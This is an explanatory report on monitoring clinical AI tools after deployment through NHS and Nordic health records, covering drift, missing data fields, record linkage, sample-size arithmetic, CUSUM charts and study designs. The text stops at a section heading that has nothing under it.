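# Using national health systems to monitor clinical AI after deployment

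## Clinical AI after deployment and what national records add

Clinical AI is machine-learning software that informs or carries out part of a patient's diagnosis, treatment or record-keeping. Its developers fit it to many past cases instead of writing its rules by hand. Scan-reading programs score images such as mammograms (breast X-rays) for signs of cancer, and may replace one of the two people who would otherwise read each image. Risk-prediction programs use the vital signs and blood results in a patient's electronic record to estimate the chance of a condition such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and raise an alert when it passes a set threshold. Note-writing programs turn audio of a consultation into a draft entry for the doctor to check and sign.

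All of these can cause harm without obviously failing. A scan reader can miss a tumour. A draft note can include a wrong dose that the next doctor trusts. A sepsis model can produce so many false alerts that the useful ones are hard to pick out. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) found that even if hospitals silenced repeat alerts for eight hours, only a small share of the remaining alerts would point to a real case.

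Regulators examine clinical AI products before sale. Post-market surveillance is the collection and analysis of safety and performance data on a medical product once it is in use. Tax-funded national health systems, chiefly the NHS in the United Kingdom and the Nordic systems, seem well suited to this because they keep records on almost the whole population and can link them. But hospitals and registries created those records to run care, pay for it and count disease, not to monitor software.

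### Why one approval test cannot settle safety

A test before approval measures a program on particular patients, scanners and staff at a particular time, so its results may not hold in other settings or later. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested Google's mammography program on the mammograms of 115,973 women screened by the NHS in 2015 and 2016, and it found more cancers than the first human reader had. In 2023 they ran it at 12 London screening sites without affecting anyone's care. With the threshold they had chosen from older data, it marked 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other for recall (further tests), compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the program's recall rates fell to 6.7% and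 10%.

The program could still tell cancers from healthy breasts as well as before. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen healthy case, was 0.98 in both phases, but the old threshold no longer suited the new images. In live use, the extra cases it flagged would have gone to the panel that settles disagreements between readers, and some healthy women would have been recalled. The problem was also hard to track because the two services found 73 cancers among 9,266 women over the whole exercise, and the rates fluctuated from week to week.

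*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) explains why clinical AI can become less accurate after deployment. These programs make predictions using correlations between patient data and outcomes, which hold only while patients, equipment and medical practice resemble those in the training data. Freezing the software after approval does not keep it accurate, because the hospital around it keeps changing.

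### Four kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in an AI tool's inputs, its outputs, the link between inputs and the right answer, or how staff use the tool. Changes in the inputs (X) and in their link to the right answer (Y) can be separated statistically. The tool's accuracy depends on the joint distribution of X and Y, which factors as P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X). P(X) describes the mix of patients and images coming in, and P(Y | X) describes how likely each answer is to be right for given inputs. Either can change without the other. A new threshold can sometimes correct for a change in the inputs, while a change in their link to the right answer may require a new model.

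Breast screening offers a clear example of input drift. De Vries and colleagues found in 2023 that a mammography AI flagged about four times as many women for recall after an upgrade to the scanners' image-processing software. The upgrade had changed the sharpness of the images in a way people could hardly see. Resetting the AI's threshold brought the rate back to normal. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) examined how much British machines differ in their software and settings. Hospital physicists regularly X-ray a test object with breast-like structures, and each image file has a header that lists the machine's settings. From the headers for 498 machines, the team counted seven models, each running between two and seven versions of its workstation software. Some Siemens machines used a dose 50% above standard. The software version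 behind the fourfold increase appeared in the one department whose files went back to 2011. The team ran no AI on these images, so the audit measures how much opportunity there is for drift but not how much occurs.

Output drift is the easiest kind of drift to measure because it doesn't require knowing whether each output was correct. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) reports that the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, between three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first Covid-19 case. Over the same period, sepsis alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day, and the share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Alert counts alone can't show whether the model was failing or the patients were sicker, and both were plausible in the spring of 2020. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based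 Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found a more gradual rise in alerts for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at one hospital, although the conditions had not become more common. Patients' records contained more observations over time, which probably raised the scores. A second hospital showed no such rise.

A change in the link between inputs and the right answer is harder to identify. The NHS's official guidance, *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies*, calls this "concept drift" and gives a hypothetical example of a tool that diagnoses Covid-19 from symptoms. When a new variant brings different symptoms, the same symptoms no longer indicate the same disease. Recorded cases tend to involve several changes at once. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on clinical AI after the development stage, cites a case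 in which Chi and colleagues traced a model's decline to a changed link between predictors and outcomes, but also to changes in the patients and in how often the event occurred.

Staff performance can change after AI is introduced, even if the software stays the same. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced a polyp-detection program. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns that such a short before-and-after comparison cannot rule out a change in the patients or the season as the cause.

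A Norwegian trial, by contrast, found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) used results from the national quality registry to follow 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. Their finding does not fully contradict the Polish one, partly because they counted polyps of at least 5 mm rather than adenomas. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp after the use of AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The interval is consistent with a real decline, though a smaller one than the Polish estimate of 0.69.

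### What surveillance has to record

In 2021 Peter Embí, a professor of biomedical informatics at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, coined the term "algorithmovigilance" for the work of catching such changes. In *Enabling Effectiveness, Safety, and Equity via Algorithmovigilance*, a talk to a US federal advisory committee, Embí (2024) defines it as the methods and activities for the "evaluation, monitoring, understanding, and prevention of adverse effects of algorithms in health care". The idea is modelled on pharmacovigilance, the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines in use. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* argues that the parallel holds because doctors also widely prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work. The practice is far less developed than the idea. El Arab and colleagues screened 628 publications and found 18 that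 met their criteria, only a few of which monitored a tool in live use.

This kind of surveillance needs five things. The first is an exposure record, which shows that staff used a particular tool on a particular patient, and the second is the software version. The third is the outcome, meaning what the patient turned out to have or what happened next. The fourth is the denominator, the number of times staff used the tool, which is needed to turn a count of harms into a rate. Reports to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British staff and patients notify the regulator of suspected harm, don't include this number. The fifth is a comparison group of similar patients whose care did not involve the tool, because radiologists miss some cancers with or without AI.

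Two versions of a clinical AI program can have similar overall results but flag different patients. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of one commercial program on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. Among other things, they looked at interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a negative screening test and the next scheduled one. The old version gave its top risk score to 90 of the 200 interval cancers and the new one to 89, but 24 of the cancers had lost the top score and 23 others had gained it. Whether the program marked a woman's mammogram as high-risk could therefore depend on which version her clinic was running.

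A version number may not be enough either. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* points out that thresholds, data interfaces and the code that prepares the inputs all alter what the user sees. Kelly and colleagues changed the threshold halfway through their London exercise, which cut the recall rate at one service by about two fifths. A log of only the program's version would not have recorded that change.

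### One chest X-ray

When a GP in England sends a 66-year-old man with a cough for a chest X-ray, the hospital may use AI to pick out possible lung cancers, as a growing number do. *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics* describes a national fund that helps 12 NHS networks adopt such tools. The X-ray machine sends the image to the hospital's picture archive, with the machine's settings in the file header. Routing software may then use the header to select which algorithms, if any, to run, as *State of the AI* describes for one radiology department. The result can return as a structured report, a standard file format that, according to Radiology Today, now carries AI findings into picture archives and patient records. A radiologist looks at the image and writes a report in the radiology information system, which also holds the request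 and the times.

On the day of the scan, the exposure record and the version probably exist in the router's log, on the supplier's server or in the structured report, but they stay there. The hospital sends out only an extract from its radiology information system. Every provider of NHS-funded imaging in England has had to send one each month since April 2012, according to the NHS Data Model and Dictionary's *Diagnostic Imaging Data Set* entry. The central collection covers the patient, the referrer, the hospital, the type of examination and the key dates, according to NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Data Set (DIDS) data product*. It does not include the images. NHS England's *Data item guidance*, dated June 2026, lists the collection's items and has no entry for whether an AI tool read the image or which version was used.

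The NHS's Diagnostic Imaging Data Set has no field for AI, even though it was recently revised. The new version came into use on 1 April 2026, and the *Diagnostic Imaging Data Set* (2025) notice gave hospitals until 31 October to conform. NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Data Set (DIDS) v2.0 user guidance* lists additions that include the time of the request, the specialty of the referring service and a code for referrals from screening programmes. Hospitals and their suppliers had to alter their systems anyway, so adding a field for AI at the same time would have cost little extra.

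The outcome is much better recorded. Suppose the radiologist reports the X-ray as clear and the man turns out eight months later to have lung cancer. The diagnosis will appear in the national cancer registration data, his admissions in the hospital statistics and, if he dies, the cause in the death register. Analysts can link all of these to the X-ray, but not quickly, because hospitals have three months to submit their imaging data, and six during the new version's first year.

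Without a record of which chest X-rays the AI read, analysts lack both the denominator for a rate of harm and a clear comparison group. The data set gives only the total number of chest X-rays. Analysts can use dates instead, counting every chest X-ray taken after a hospital switched on its tool as exposed and comparing these with earlier X-rays or with those from hospitals without the tool. This method also counts images that the tool could not process, and it does not account for updates.

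Much of the best evidence on AI comes from breast screening, but NHS England notes that the imaging data set does not include breast screening. The screening programme has its own national software, which could not write AI results back automatically when Kelly and colleagues ran their study.

### How personal numbers join the records

Patient outcomes can be followed across services because each service's records carry the same number for the same person. The NHS number has ten digits, and the last is a check on the other nine. It is calculated by multiplying the first nine digits by 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 2, adding up the products, dividing by 11 and subtracting the remainder from 11. (A result of 11 counts as 0, and a result of 10 makes the number invalid.) Every NHS number in the imaging data set must pass this check, which catches most typing errors. Hospitals also state whether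 they have verified the number against the national patient index, and NHS England warns that reports that need reliable linkage may exclude records without that confirmation.

Denmark introduced its personal number, the CPR number, in 1968, and Sweden, Norway, Finland and Iceland have equivalents. Unlike the NHS number, these numbers are also used for tax and schooling, so researchers can, within legal limits, link a person's medical history to their income or education.

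Linking the records then means matching rows across registers. The hospital register has a row for the X-ray, the prescribing register has one for each medicine, the cancer registry has one for the diagnosis and the death register has one for the death. A data centre typically replaces the personal number with a code that is the same in every table, then matches rows by that code. For the man with the cough, the joined rows might show a chest X-ray reported clear in March, antibiotics two days later and lung cancer in November. This is a signal, a pattern that suggests possible harm and calls for investigation. It does not prove harm, because the tumour may not have been visible in March. Whether enough such cases accumulate to show anything depends on the sample size.

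### One funder, many systems

The term "single-payer", which writers often use for these health systems, is misleading because it describes who pays, not who runs the hospitals or buys the software. The NHS is four systems, one each for England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In England, many separate trusts run the hospitals and choose much of their own equipment. The imaging data set covers only England. The NHS number is the main identifier in England and Wales, but Scotland and Northern Ireland use their own numbers.

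Local practice varies even within a national programme. Of the five screening services in the retrospective study by Kelly and colleagues, two sent every proposed recall to a panel and three sent only the cases on which readers disagreed. The second reader could see the first reader's opinion in four of the services but not in the fifth. The same AI would therefore change different decisions in different services. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) studied the NHS chest programme in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*. According to El Arab and colleagues, the obstacles identified in that study included data linkage, staffing, contracts and getting systems to work together.

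Nordic health care is also largely regional. Elected regions run the hospitals in Denmark and Sweden, counties run them in Finland, and state-owned regional health authorities run them in Norway. The national part consists mostly of the personal number and the registers of disease, prescriptions and deaths. These can supply outcomes for almost anyone, but they can't show that a patient was exposed to an AI tool if the regional hospital never sent that record.

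National patient records are limited in the United States. Congress called for a national patient identifier in 1996 but blocked funding for it two years later, and patients' records often don't follow them when they change insurer or move to another state. Some American hospitals may well monitor their own AI more closely than a typical NHS trust does. Embí describes a system at Vanderbilt with dashboards, a way to report adverse events and teams to respond to them. But if one hospital's AI misses a cancer and a different hospital later finds it, the first hospital may never learn of the error.

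## Statistical limits on detecting harm in linked records

Even a hospital that learned of every cancer its AI missed would struggle to tell whether the tool was getting worse or misses had risen by chance. Such harms are rare, so one hospital's count can vary widely from year to year. Pooling records from a whole country reduces this variation relative to the total. But it does not remove bias, which can make a tool look safer or more dangerous than it is, however many patients the records cover.

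### How many women a comparison needs

Suppose that 2.0 in every 1,000 women develop an interval cancer after ordinary screening, and 2.4 do after screening with an AI tool that misses more tumours. Analysts need to work out how many women to follow in each group to detect this difference. They conventionally use a 5% significance level, so that a harmless tool would trigger a false finding in 5% of comparisons. They also usually aim for 80% power, so that the test would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five.

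Write p₁ = 0.0020 and p₂ = 0.0024 for the two rates and n for the number of women in each group. Chance makes the observed gap between the groups vary around the true gap, and the typical size of that variation, the standard error, is

√{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

A test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the observed gap to clear that line 80% of the time, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So p₂ − p₁ must equal 2.80 standard errors, and solving for n gives

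n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² = 7.85 × 0.00439 / 0.00000016 ≈ 215,000

In groups of that size, analysts would expect 430 interval cancers without the tool and 516 with it, a difference of 86. Chance alone would typically move that difference by about 31. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, detecting a rise half as large would require roughly four times as many women.

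A single screening service is far too small to detect this rise. NHS England's *Screening Quality Assurance visit report* (2025) gives the eligible population of the Nottingham City service as 102,442 women. The service invites each woman every three years, and national uptake is 70.6% (NHS England, *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high*, 2026), so Nottingham probably screens about 24,000 women a year. At that rate, screening 215,000 women with the tool would take nine years. If the service compared one year with the tool to one year without it, it would expect 58 interval cancers against 48, and the test would detect the rise only about 15% of the time. The rate would have to rise from 2.0 to about 3.3 per 1,000 for such a comparison to detect it reliably.

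England's routine programme screened 1.94 million women in 2024/25. If half the services used the tool and half did not, both groups would reach the required size in less than three months, and comparing them for a full year could detect a rise from 2.0 to about 2.2. A region falls in between. The Midlands screened 916,435 women in the three years to March 2025, according to NHS England's *More Midlands women up to date with breast screening* (2026). At that pace, it would need about 17 months to fill both groups.

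The official guidance on interval cancers, *Breast screening* (2024), puts the true English rate nearer 3 per 1,000 women over three years. At that rate, detecting a 20% rise takes about 143,000 women per group. *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2020) reports that about 6,000 women in England develop an interval cancer each year. A 20% rise would therefore mean about 1,200 more cases a year.

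A rise of a fifth would also take an unusually serious failure, because most interval cancers are not reading errors. When readers re-examine the earlier mammogram, they find no visible cancer in about 80% of cases and very subtle changes in 13%. Most readers would have caught the cancer in only 7% of cases, or about 0.2 per 1,000 women screened. If an AI tool doubled the number of these misses, the overall interval cancer rate would rise from 3.0 to 3.2 per 1,000. Detecting that increase would take 1.1 million women per group, or more than a year of screening for the whole of England.

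Counting only the plain misses would cut the number of women needed to about 112,000 per group, a tenth as many. Having readers re-examine old images may therefore help more than linking ten times as many records. The guidance already requires this review, by at least two reviewers who first judge the old mammogram without seeing the images from the diagnosis, but practice varies. After a visit in May 2025, inspectors told the Nottingham service to introduce a formal review process for interval cancers.

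### Waiting for the cancers to appear

However large the population, most interval cancers take more than a year to appear. Bennett, Sellars and Moss (2011), in *Interval cancers in the NHS breast cancer screening programme*, found 0.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the first year after a negative screen, 1.13 in the second and 1.22 in the third, so fewer than a fifth of the three-year total appeared in the first year.

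If analysts stop the follow-up early, they have fewer cancers to count and need more women. The table applies the formula above to a rise of a fifth at each length of follow-up. The times include both screening the women and waiting for the cancers to appear. They are calculated on the assumption that the single service compares women screened with the tool to an equal number in its past records, and that half the services in England use the tool.

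| Follow-up | Interval cancers per 1,000 | Women needed per group | Time for one service | Time for England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.55 | 784,000 | 34 years | 22 months |
| 24 months | 1.68 | 256,000 | 13 years | 27 months |
| 36 months | 2.90 | 148,000 | 9 years | 38 months |

The shortest follow-up gives England its quickest answer but gives the single service its slowest. A national system can therefore use its larger numbers to detect harm sooner, which a hospital can't. Even so, nearly two years is a long time to run a tool that misses a fifth more cancers, and the manufacturer may well have replaced that version by then.

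Administrative delays have historically been longer than the wait for cancers to appear. Bennett and colleagues reported in 2011 on women screened between 1997 and 2003. The NHS Breast Screening Programme's *National collation of breast interval cancer data* (2012) covered women screened in 2004–05, whose three years of follow-up had ended by March 2008, nearly five years before the report came out. Under current guidance, services should open a record as soon as they identify an interval cancer and enter the imaging details within six months, so a modern system should produce results sooner.

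Analysts can also save time by tracking an outcome that occurs sooner. Feng and colleagues suggest that those monitoring a tool for predicting 30-day survival could track how well it predicts 5-day survival, as an early warning. In breast screening, the natural choice is the number of cancers found at screening, about 9 per 1,000. If the extra interval cancers are ones that screening used to find, a rise of 0.6 per 1,000 in interval cancers implies a fall in detection from 9.0 to 8.4 or lower. Detecting that fall takes about 376,000 women per group, which England screens in under five months, and the biopsies follow within weeks. A fall in detection is a good reason to investigate, but a steady rate doesn't prove safety, because the tool could be missing dangerous tumours while finding more slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm.

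### The risk-adjusted CUSUM

The calculations so far assume that analysts test the data once, after all the data have been collected. Someone responsible for a tool in daily use wants to check after every patient, and repeating an ordinary significance test that often would produce false findings far more often than 5% of the time. The risk-adjusted CUSUM (cumulative sum) is a running score designed for continual checking. It needs a record of every patient, harmed or not, whereas the disproportionality measures that drug regulators use rely on reports of harm alone.

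Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, developed it with data on 6,994 heart operations at one British centre. Before monitoring starts, analysts fit a model to past patients that gives each new patient a predicted risk p of the bad outcome, here death within 30 days. They also choose an odds ratio R, the size of deterioration they want to catch. R = 2 means a doubling of the odds. When a patient's outcome y is known (1 for a death, 0 for survival), the score changes by

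W = y·ln R − ln(1 − p + Rp)

The formula compares the probability of a patient's outcome under two hypotheses, one that the odds of death are as predicted and one that they are R times higher, where R is greater than 1. Under the second hypothesis, a patient with predicted risk p has a risk of Rp / (1 − p + Rp). Dividing that by p gives R / (1 − p + Rp), the ratio of the two probabilities of death, and the logarithm of this ratio is the score for a death. For a survivor, the ratio of the two probabilities of survival is 1 / (1 − p + Rp), and the score is its logarithm, which is negative.

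For a patient with p = 0.10 and R = 2, the term 1 − p + Rp equals 1.1. A death adds 0.693 − 0.095 = 0.598 to the running score, and a survival subtracts 0.095. The score starts at zero and never falls below it. If four such patients survive, die, survive and die, the score goes 0, 0.598, 0.503, 1.10. While deaths match the predictions, the score drifts down by an average of 0.026 per patient and keeps returning to zero. If the odds of death double, the true risk becomes 18.2% and the score drifts up by an average of about 0.031 per patient. When the score reaches a preset control limit, the chart signals, someone investigates, and the score usually restarts from zero.

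The CUSUM score cannot fall below zero, which prevents a long run of good results from hiding a later run of bad ones. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, simulated a surgeon whose patients had a 10% death rate apart from six deaths in a row just before the hundredth patient. At patient 100, the CUSUM was over its limit in every simulation, while an older type of chart with no floor at zero was over its limit in 32%.

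Risk adjustment matters because a death is weaker evidence of a problem when the patient was already likely to die. In the heart surgery data, a death in the lowest risk group added 0.67 to the chart's score, while the death of a patient whose predicted risk was a little over half added 0.26. Steiner and colleagues also charted the trainee surgeons separately. The trainees' patients had a death rate of 2.5%, against 6.6% for the whole centre, so on an unadjusted chart the trainees looked much better than their seniors. But they had operated on the straightforward cases, and when an operation went wrong, a consultant took over and the case was recorded under the consultant's name. An AI tool would similarly look better than it is if a hospital ran it only on routine scans.

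Every CUSUM chart eventually raises a false alarm by chance, so choosing a control limit means choosing how often to accept one. Steiner and colleagues set the limit at 4.5, which gave an average of one false alarm per 9,600 patients, or about one every nine years at the centre they studied. A lower limit detects problems sooner but raises more false alarms. Steiner and Woodall accepted about one per 1,300 patients, and their charts were still slow to detect modest changes. When the death rate was 2% instead of the expected 1%, only 32% of charts were over the limit at patient 200.

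The CUSUM also needs large numbers of women when the outcome is rare. With a limit of 4.5 and an expected 3 interval cancers per 1,000, the score would cross the limit after roughly 4,000 women if the odds doubled, which is two months of screening in Nottingham. A chart tuned to a rise of a fifth would need roughly 80,000 women. Nottingham screens that many in a little over three years and England in about two weeks, though a national chart with that limit would also give a false alarm about once a year. These times don't include the wait for the cancers to appear.

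### Bristol and Shipman

Two British scandals provide the best-known evidence that charts like these can expose harm in existing records. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many babies died after heart surgery in the 1980s and 1990s. Harold Shipman, an English GP, killed more than 200 of his patients, most of them elderly, between 1975 and 1998, and was caught only because of a poorly forged will.

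In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied the sequential probability ratio test, a close relative of the CUSUM, to the records from both cases. The test uses the same kind of score as the CUSUM but lets it go below zero. It stops when the score reaches an upper limit, which indicates harm, or a lower limit, which indicates no harm. The limits depend on the error rates the analyst will accept. *Severe head injury in children*, a study of intensive care in England and Wales, gives them as 4.6 for error rates of 1% and 2.9 for error rates of 5%.

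For Bristol, the test could have raised an alarm once the 1991 national register of heart surgery was published. For Shipman, it could have done so in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and whom the analysts compared him with. The researchers also applied the test to a team of heart surgeons in London, and it raised no alarm.

The twelve-year gap in the Shipman result is the most useful part. Both analyses cover the same murders and use the same method, but the alarm comes either thirteen years or one year before the killings ended, depending on the data and comparison group. At Bristol, too, the alarm could not be raised until national figures were available. Countries with good registers therefore have an advantage. However, the analysts already knew which doctors were guilty, and a method that finds a known killer may also flag many innocent people.

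*Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes a pilot for the public inquiry into Harold Shipman, a GP who murdered his patients. With only crude risk adjustment, many GPs' death rates crossed the alarm limit for innocent reasons, such as looking after care homes. A hospital that uses AI mainly on its frailest patients could set off the same kind of false alarm. Harm from AI would also be harder to detect than Shipman's murders, because analysts could match deaths to a GP, but England's imaging data has no field for AI.

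### Too many charts

A national monitor would have to run many charts, and each could raise a false alarm. If 20 of 1,000 charts tracked tools that had got worse, a test at the 5% level would flag about 49 of the 980 sound tools. Even if the test also caught all 20 bad ones, about seven in ten alarms would be false. At a threshold of 0.001, it would flag about one sound tool.

In 2007 England's health care regulator, then the Healthcare Commission, began to run CUSUMs on deaths in NHS hospitals. About 1,200 groups of patients at 160 hospital trusts made nearly 200,000 charts possible, although staff merged the smallest groups. The designers wanted fewer than 10% of alarms to be false. They repeatedly calculated a threshold near 0.001, so they fixed it there, partly because a threshold that changed with the data was hard to justify to outsiders.

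The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter. Staff checked whether a hospital's mix of patients or the way it recorded data could explain the figures. Between August 2007 and July 2008 there were 85 alerts, and after these checks staff took up 42 with the hospital concerned. In 2009–10 about 30% of alerts led a hospital to adopt an improvement plan. That is a respectable yield for an automatic screen, and the workload was manageable. But an improvement plan doesn't confirm that patients had died needlessly, only that the hospital found something to improve.

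Stricter significance thresholds require larger samples. In the breast screening example, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the requirement from 215,000 women per group to about 468,000. Analysing subgroups separately raises it further. To detect the same rise among women who make up 5% of those screened, analysts using the 0.05 threshold would need 4.3 million women in each group, which is more than four years of screening for the whole of England. A national system will therefore often be unable to show statistically that a tool is safe for small ethnic minorities or on rare makes of scanner.

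A country can limit the number of charts by running one national chart per tool version. This works for a fault in the software itself, but works badly for one that arises from a single hospital's equipment or habits. A service the size of Nottingham's accounts for little more than 1% of English screening, so if its interval cancer rate doubled, the national rate would rise by about 1%. Because local and national charts detect different problems, a country probably needs both.

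### When a correct alert prevents the event

Useful predictions also change patients' outcomes, a problem that more data cannot fix. Suppose a hospital's AI flags 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 200 of them would do so without extra treatment. The tool's precision, the share of its alerts that are right, is 20%. If doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 100 of these deteriorations, the records will show 1,000 alerts and 100 deteriorations. The precision will then appear to be 10%, even though the model has not changed.

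The tool also appears to miss a larger share of deteriorating patients than it really does. If another 50 patients deteriorate without an alert, the tool really flagged 200 of 250 cases, or 80%, but the records show 100 of 150, or 67%. As Feng and colleagues put it, a more effective tool will appear to degrade faster. A hospital that trusted these figures might switch off a tool that was saving lives. If it instead retrained the model on the new records, the model would learn that patients like the ones the doctors saved are at low risk, and might stop flagging them.

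A real decline can also go undetected. Suppose that a year later the model has got worse, and only 150 of its 1,000 flagged patients would deteriorate without intervention. Staff have grown tired of the alerts and now prevent only 50 of those deteriorations. The records again show 100 deteriorations per 1,000 alerts, so measured precision stays flat even though both the model and the staff response have got worse.

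Patients' outcomes and the tool's accuracy thus have to be interpreted together. In the first year of the example, total deteriorations fell from 250 to 150, which a CUSUM of outcomes would show as an improvement. In the second year, the CUSUM would rise if the hospital's patients had not changed in a way the risk model did not account for, but it would not show whether the software or the staff were responsible.

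This problem affects image reading less. A radiologist who acts on a correct flag orders a biopsy, which confirms the cancer instead of preventing it. The distortion is worst for tools that predict conditions doctors can quickly avert, such as low blood pressure or sepsis.

### Missing follow-up, early adopters and coding

For AI that reads medical images, the larger gap in the data is the outcomes of patients it clears. Patients with a positive result get further tests, but those with a negative result usually go home. If 100 patients have cancer and the AI flags 80, a hospital that checks only the flagged patients will find none of the 20 missed cancers. If 10 of those 20 patients return with symptoms and are diagnosed before the analysis ends, the AI will appear to have caught 80 of 90 cancers, or 89%, when it caught 80%.

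Linked national records are most useful for detecting missed cancers, because a cancer registry should record the diagnosis whichever hospital makes it. Bennett and colleagues relied on regular data exchanges between the regional screening offices and the cancer registries for their national figures on interval cancers. Few other conditions have a registry as good. If an AI misses a small wrist fracture that then heals by itself, no database will record the miss.

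Comparing hospitals that use a tool with hospitals that don't has another problem: the two groups differed before the tool arrived. Hospitals that adopt AI early may have better computer systems, more research staff or a worse shortage of radiologists. Among women screened in 2004–05, long before any of this software, regional interval cancer rates ranged from 2.10 to 3.00 per 1,000, a spread more than twice the rise of 0.4 in the worked example. If early adopters started at 2.3 and a harmful tool raised their rate to 2.7, they would still look better than late adopters at 2.9.

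Changes in how staff record illness can distort predicted risks. Steiner and colleagues mention that the standard score for heart surgery patients leaves out some real risks, such as difficult coronary arteries, because rating them depends on the surgeon's opinion. A surgeon who overrated these risks, knowingly or not, would always seem to do better than predicted. Note-writing AI could have the same effect without anyone intending it. Suppose a hospital expects 100 deaths among 1,000 patients, and then installs a tool that records more of their existing illnesses. The predicted total might rise to 130 for the same patients, so 120 deaths would look like good care even though that is 20 more than first predicted.

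Hospitals can also blame coding for alerts that reflect real harm. Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust, triggered mortality alerts from mid-2007 and repeatedly attributed them to coding difficulties. An investigation that began in March 2008 found sustained excess mortality, especially among emergency patients. Spiegelhalter and colleagues later charted the trust's stroke deaths and found that they would have crossed the alert threshold in the quarter from July to September 2007. The episode suggests that someone should check a coding explanation, for example by reviewing a sample of patients' notes, before closing the alert.

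### Designs that reduce bias and what they cost

Feng and colleagues say that randomly withholding some alerts is statistically the best way to measure a tool whose alerts change outcomes, but that the ethics of doing so need examination. In the example above, a hospital would have to withhold about 900 alerts in each period it compared to detect a fall in true precision from 20% to 15%. About 180 of the 900 patients in the first period would deteriorate, and under the example's assumptions, prompt treatment would have saved 90 of them. A hospital that believes in the tool would be unlikely to accept that.

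Withholding AI is easier to defend where the alternative is already good care. In breast screening, women in the unassisted sample would get the usual two human readers, and the main drawback would be the extra time this takes the readers. A hospital can also have a radiologist reread a random sample of the scans that the AI has cleared, which shows what the AI misses without denying any patient its use. But misses are rare. If 1 in 1,000 cleared scans contains a cancer, a radiologist who rereads 5,000 of them will find about five, far too few to show whether the tool is getting worse.

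Staggered roll-out applies the same idea to whole hospitals. Every site gets the tool, but a lottery decides the order, so during the roll-out some sites have it while similar ones don't. A health system with one funder is well placed to arrange this because it can tie each site's funding to its start date. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* sets out the protocol for a precedent within a national programme, a randomised trial in English breast screening that varied the order in which readers saw the cases.

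Randomising sites instead of patients requires more patients, because women at the same service share the same machines and readers. By the earlier formula, nine services the size of Nottingham's would see enough women in a year for each group. If the services' true rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 per 1,000, which is plausible given the regional range, a simple comparison would need about 18 services in each group. Using each service's own earlier results as a baseline would reduce that number. Some hospitals must also wait for a tool they want, and once the last one starts using it, no comparison group remains. Testing a major update a year later would require randomising the sites again.

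Where hospitals have already decided for themselves whether to use the tool, analysts can compare changes in the interval cancer rate instead of the rates themselves. Subtracting the change at hospitals without the tool from the change at hospitals with it removes any constant difference between the two sets of hospitals. This uses four rates instead of two, each with its own chance variation. The worked example would need about 411,000 women in each of the four groups, or 1.6 million altogether, though half of them would already be in the records. The method also assumes that both sets of hospitals would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which is wrong if the early adopters were already improving faster.

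For alerts that prompt treatment, other causal methods estimate what would have happened without it. One method gives extra weight to flagged patients whom staff did not treat, so that they also represent similar patients who were treated. If staff treat 80% of patients of a certain kind, each untreated one counts as five. The main advantage is that no patient loses an alert. But the estimate becomes erratic when staff treat nearly everyone, and it is wrong if staff chose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records. Feng and colleagues warn that continuous monitoring makes this worse, because the assumptions then have to hold at every point in time. Linked records can supply a patient's past diagnoses, prescriptions and blood results, but not a nurse's impression that the patient looked well enough to go without treatment.

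## Lessons from drugs, vaccines and implants

Drug regulators have spent sixty years looking for rare harms in incomplete records. First, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected drug reactions, and analysts search the reports for signals of harm. Researchers then test those signals in linked records, which cover both people who took the drug and people who did not. For implants, hospitals must also record which product the surgeon put in so that failures of each product can be counted.

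### Yellow Cards and the two-by-two table

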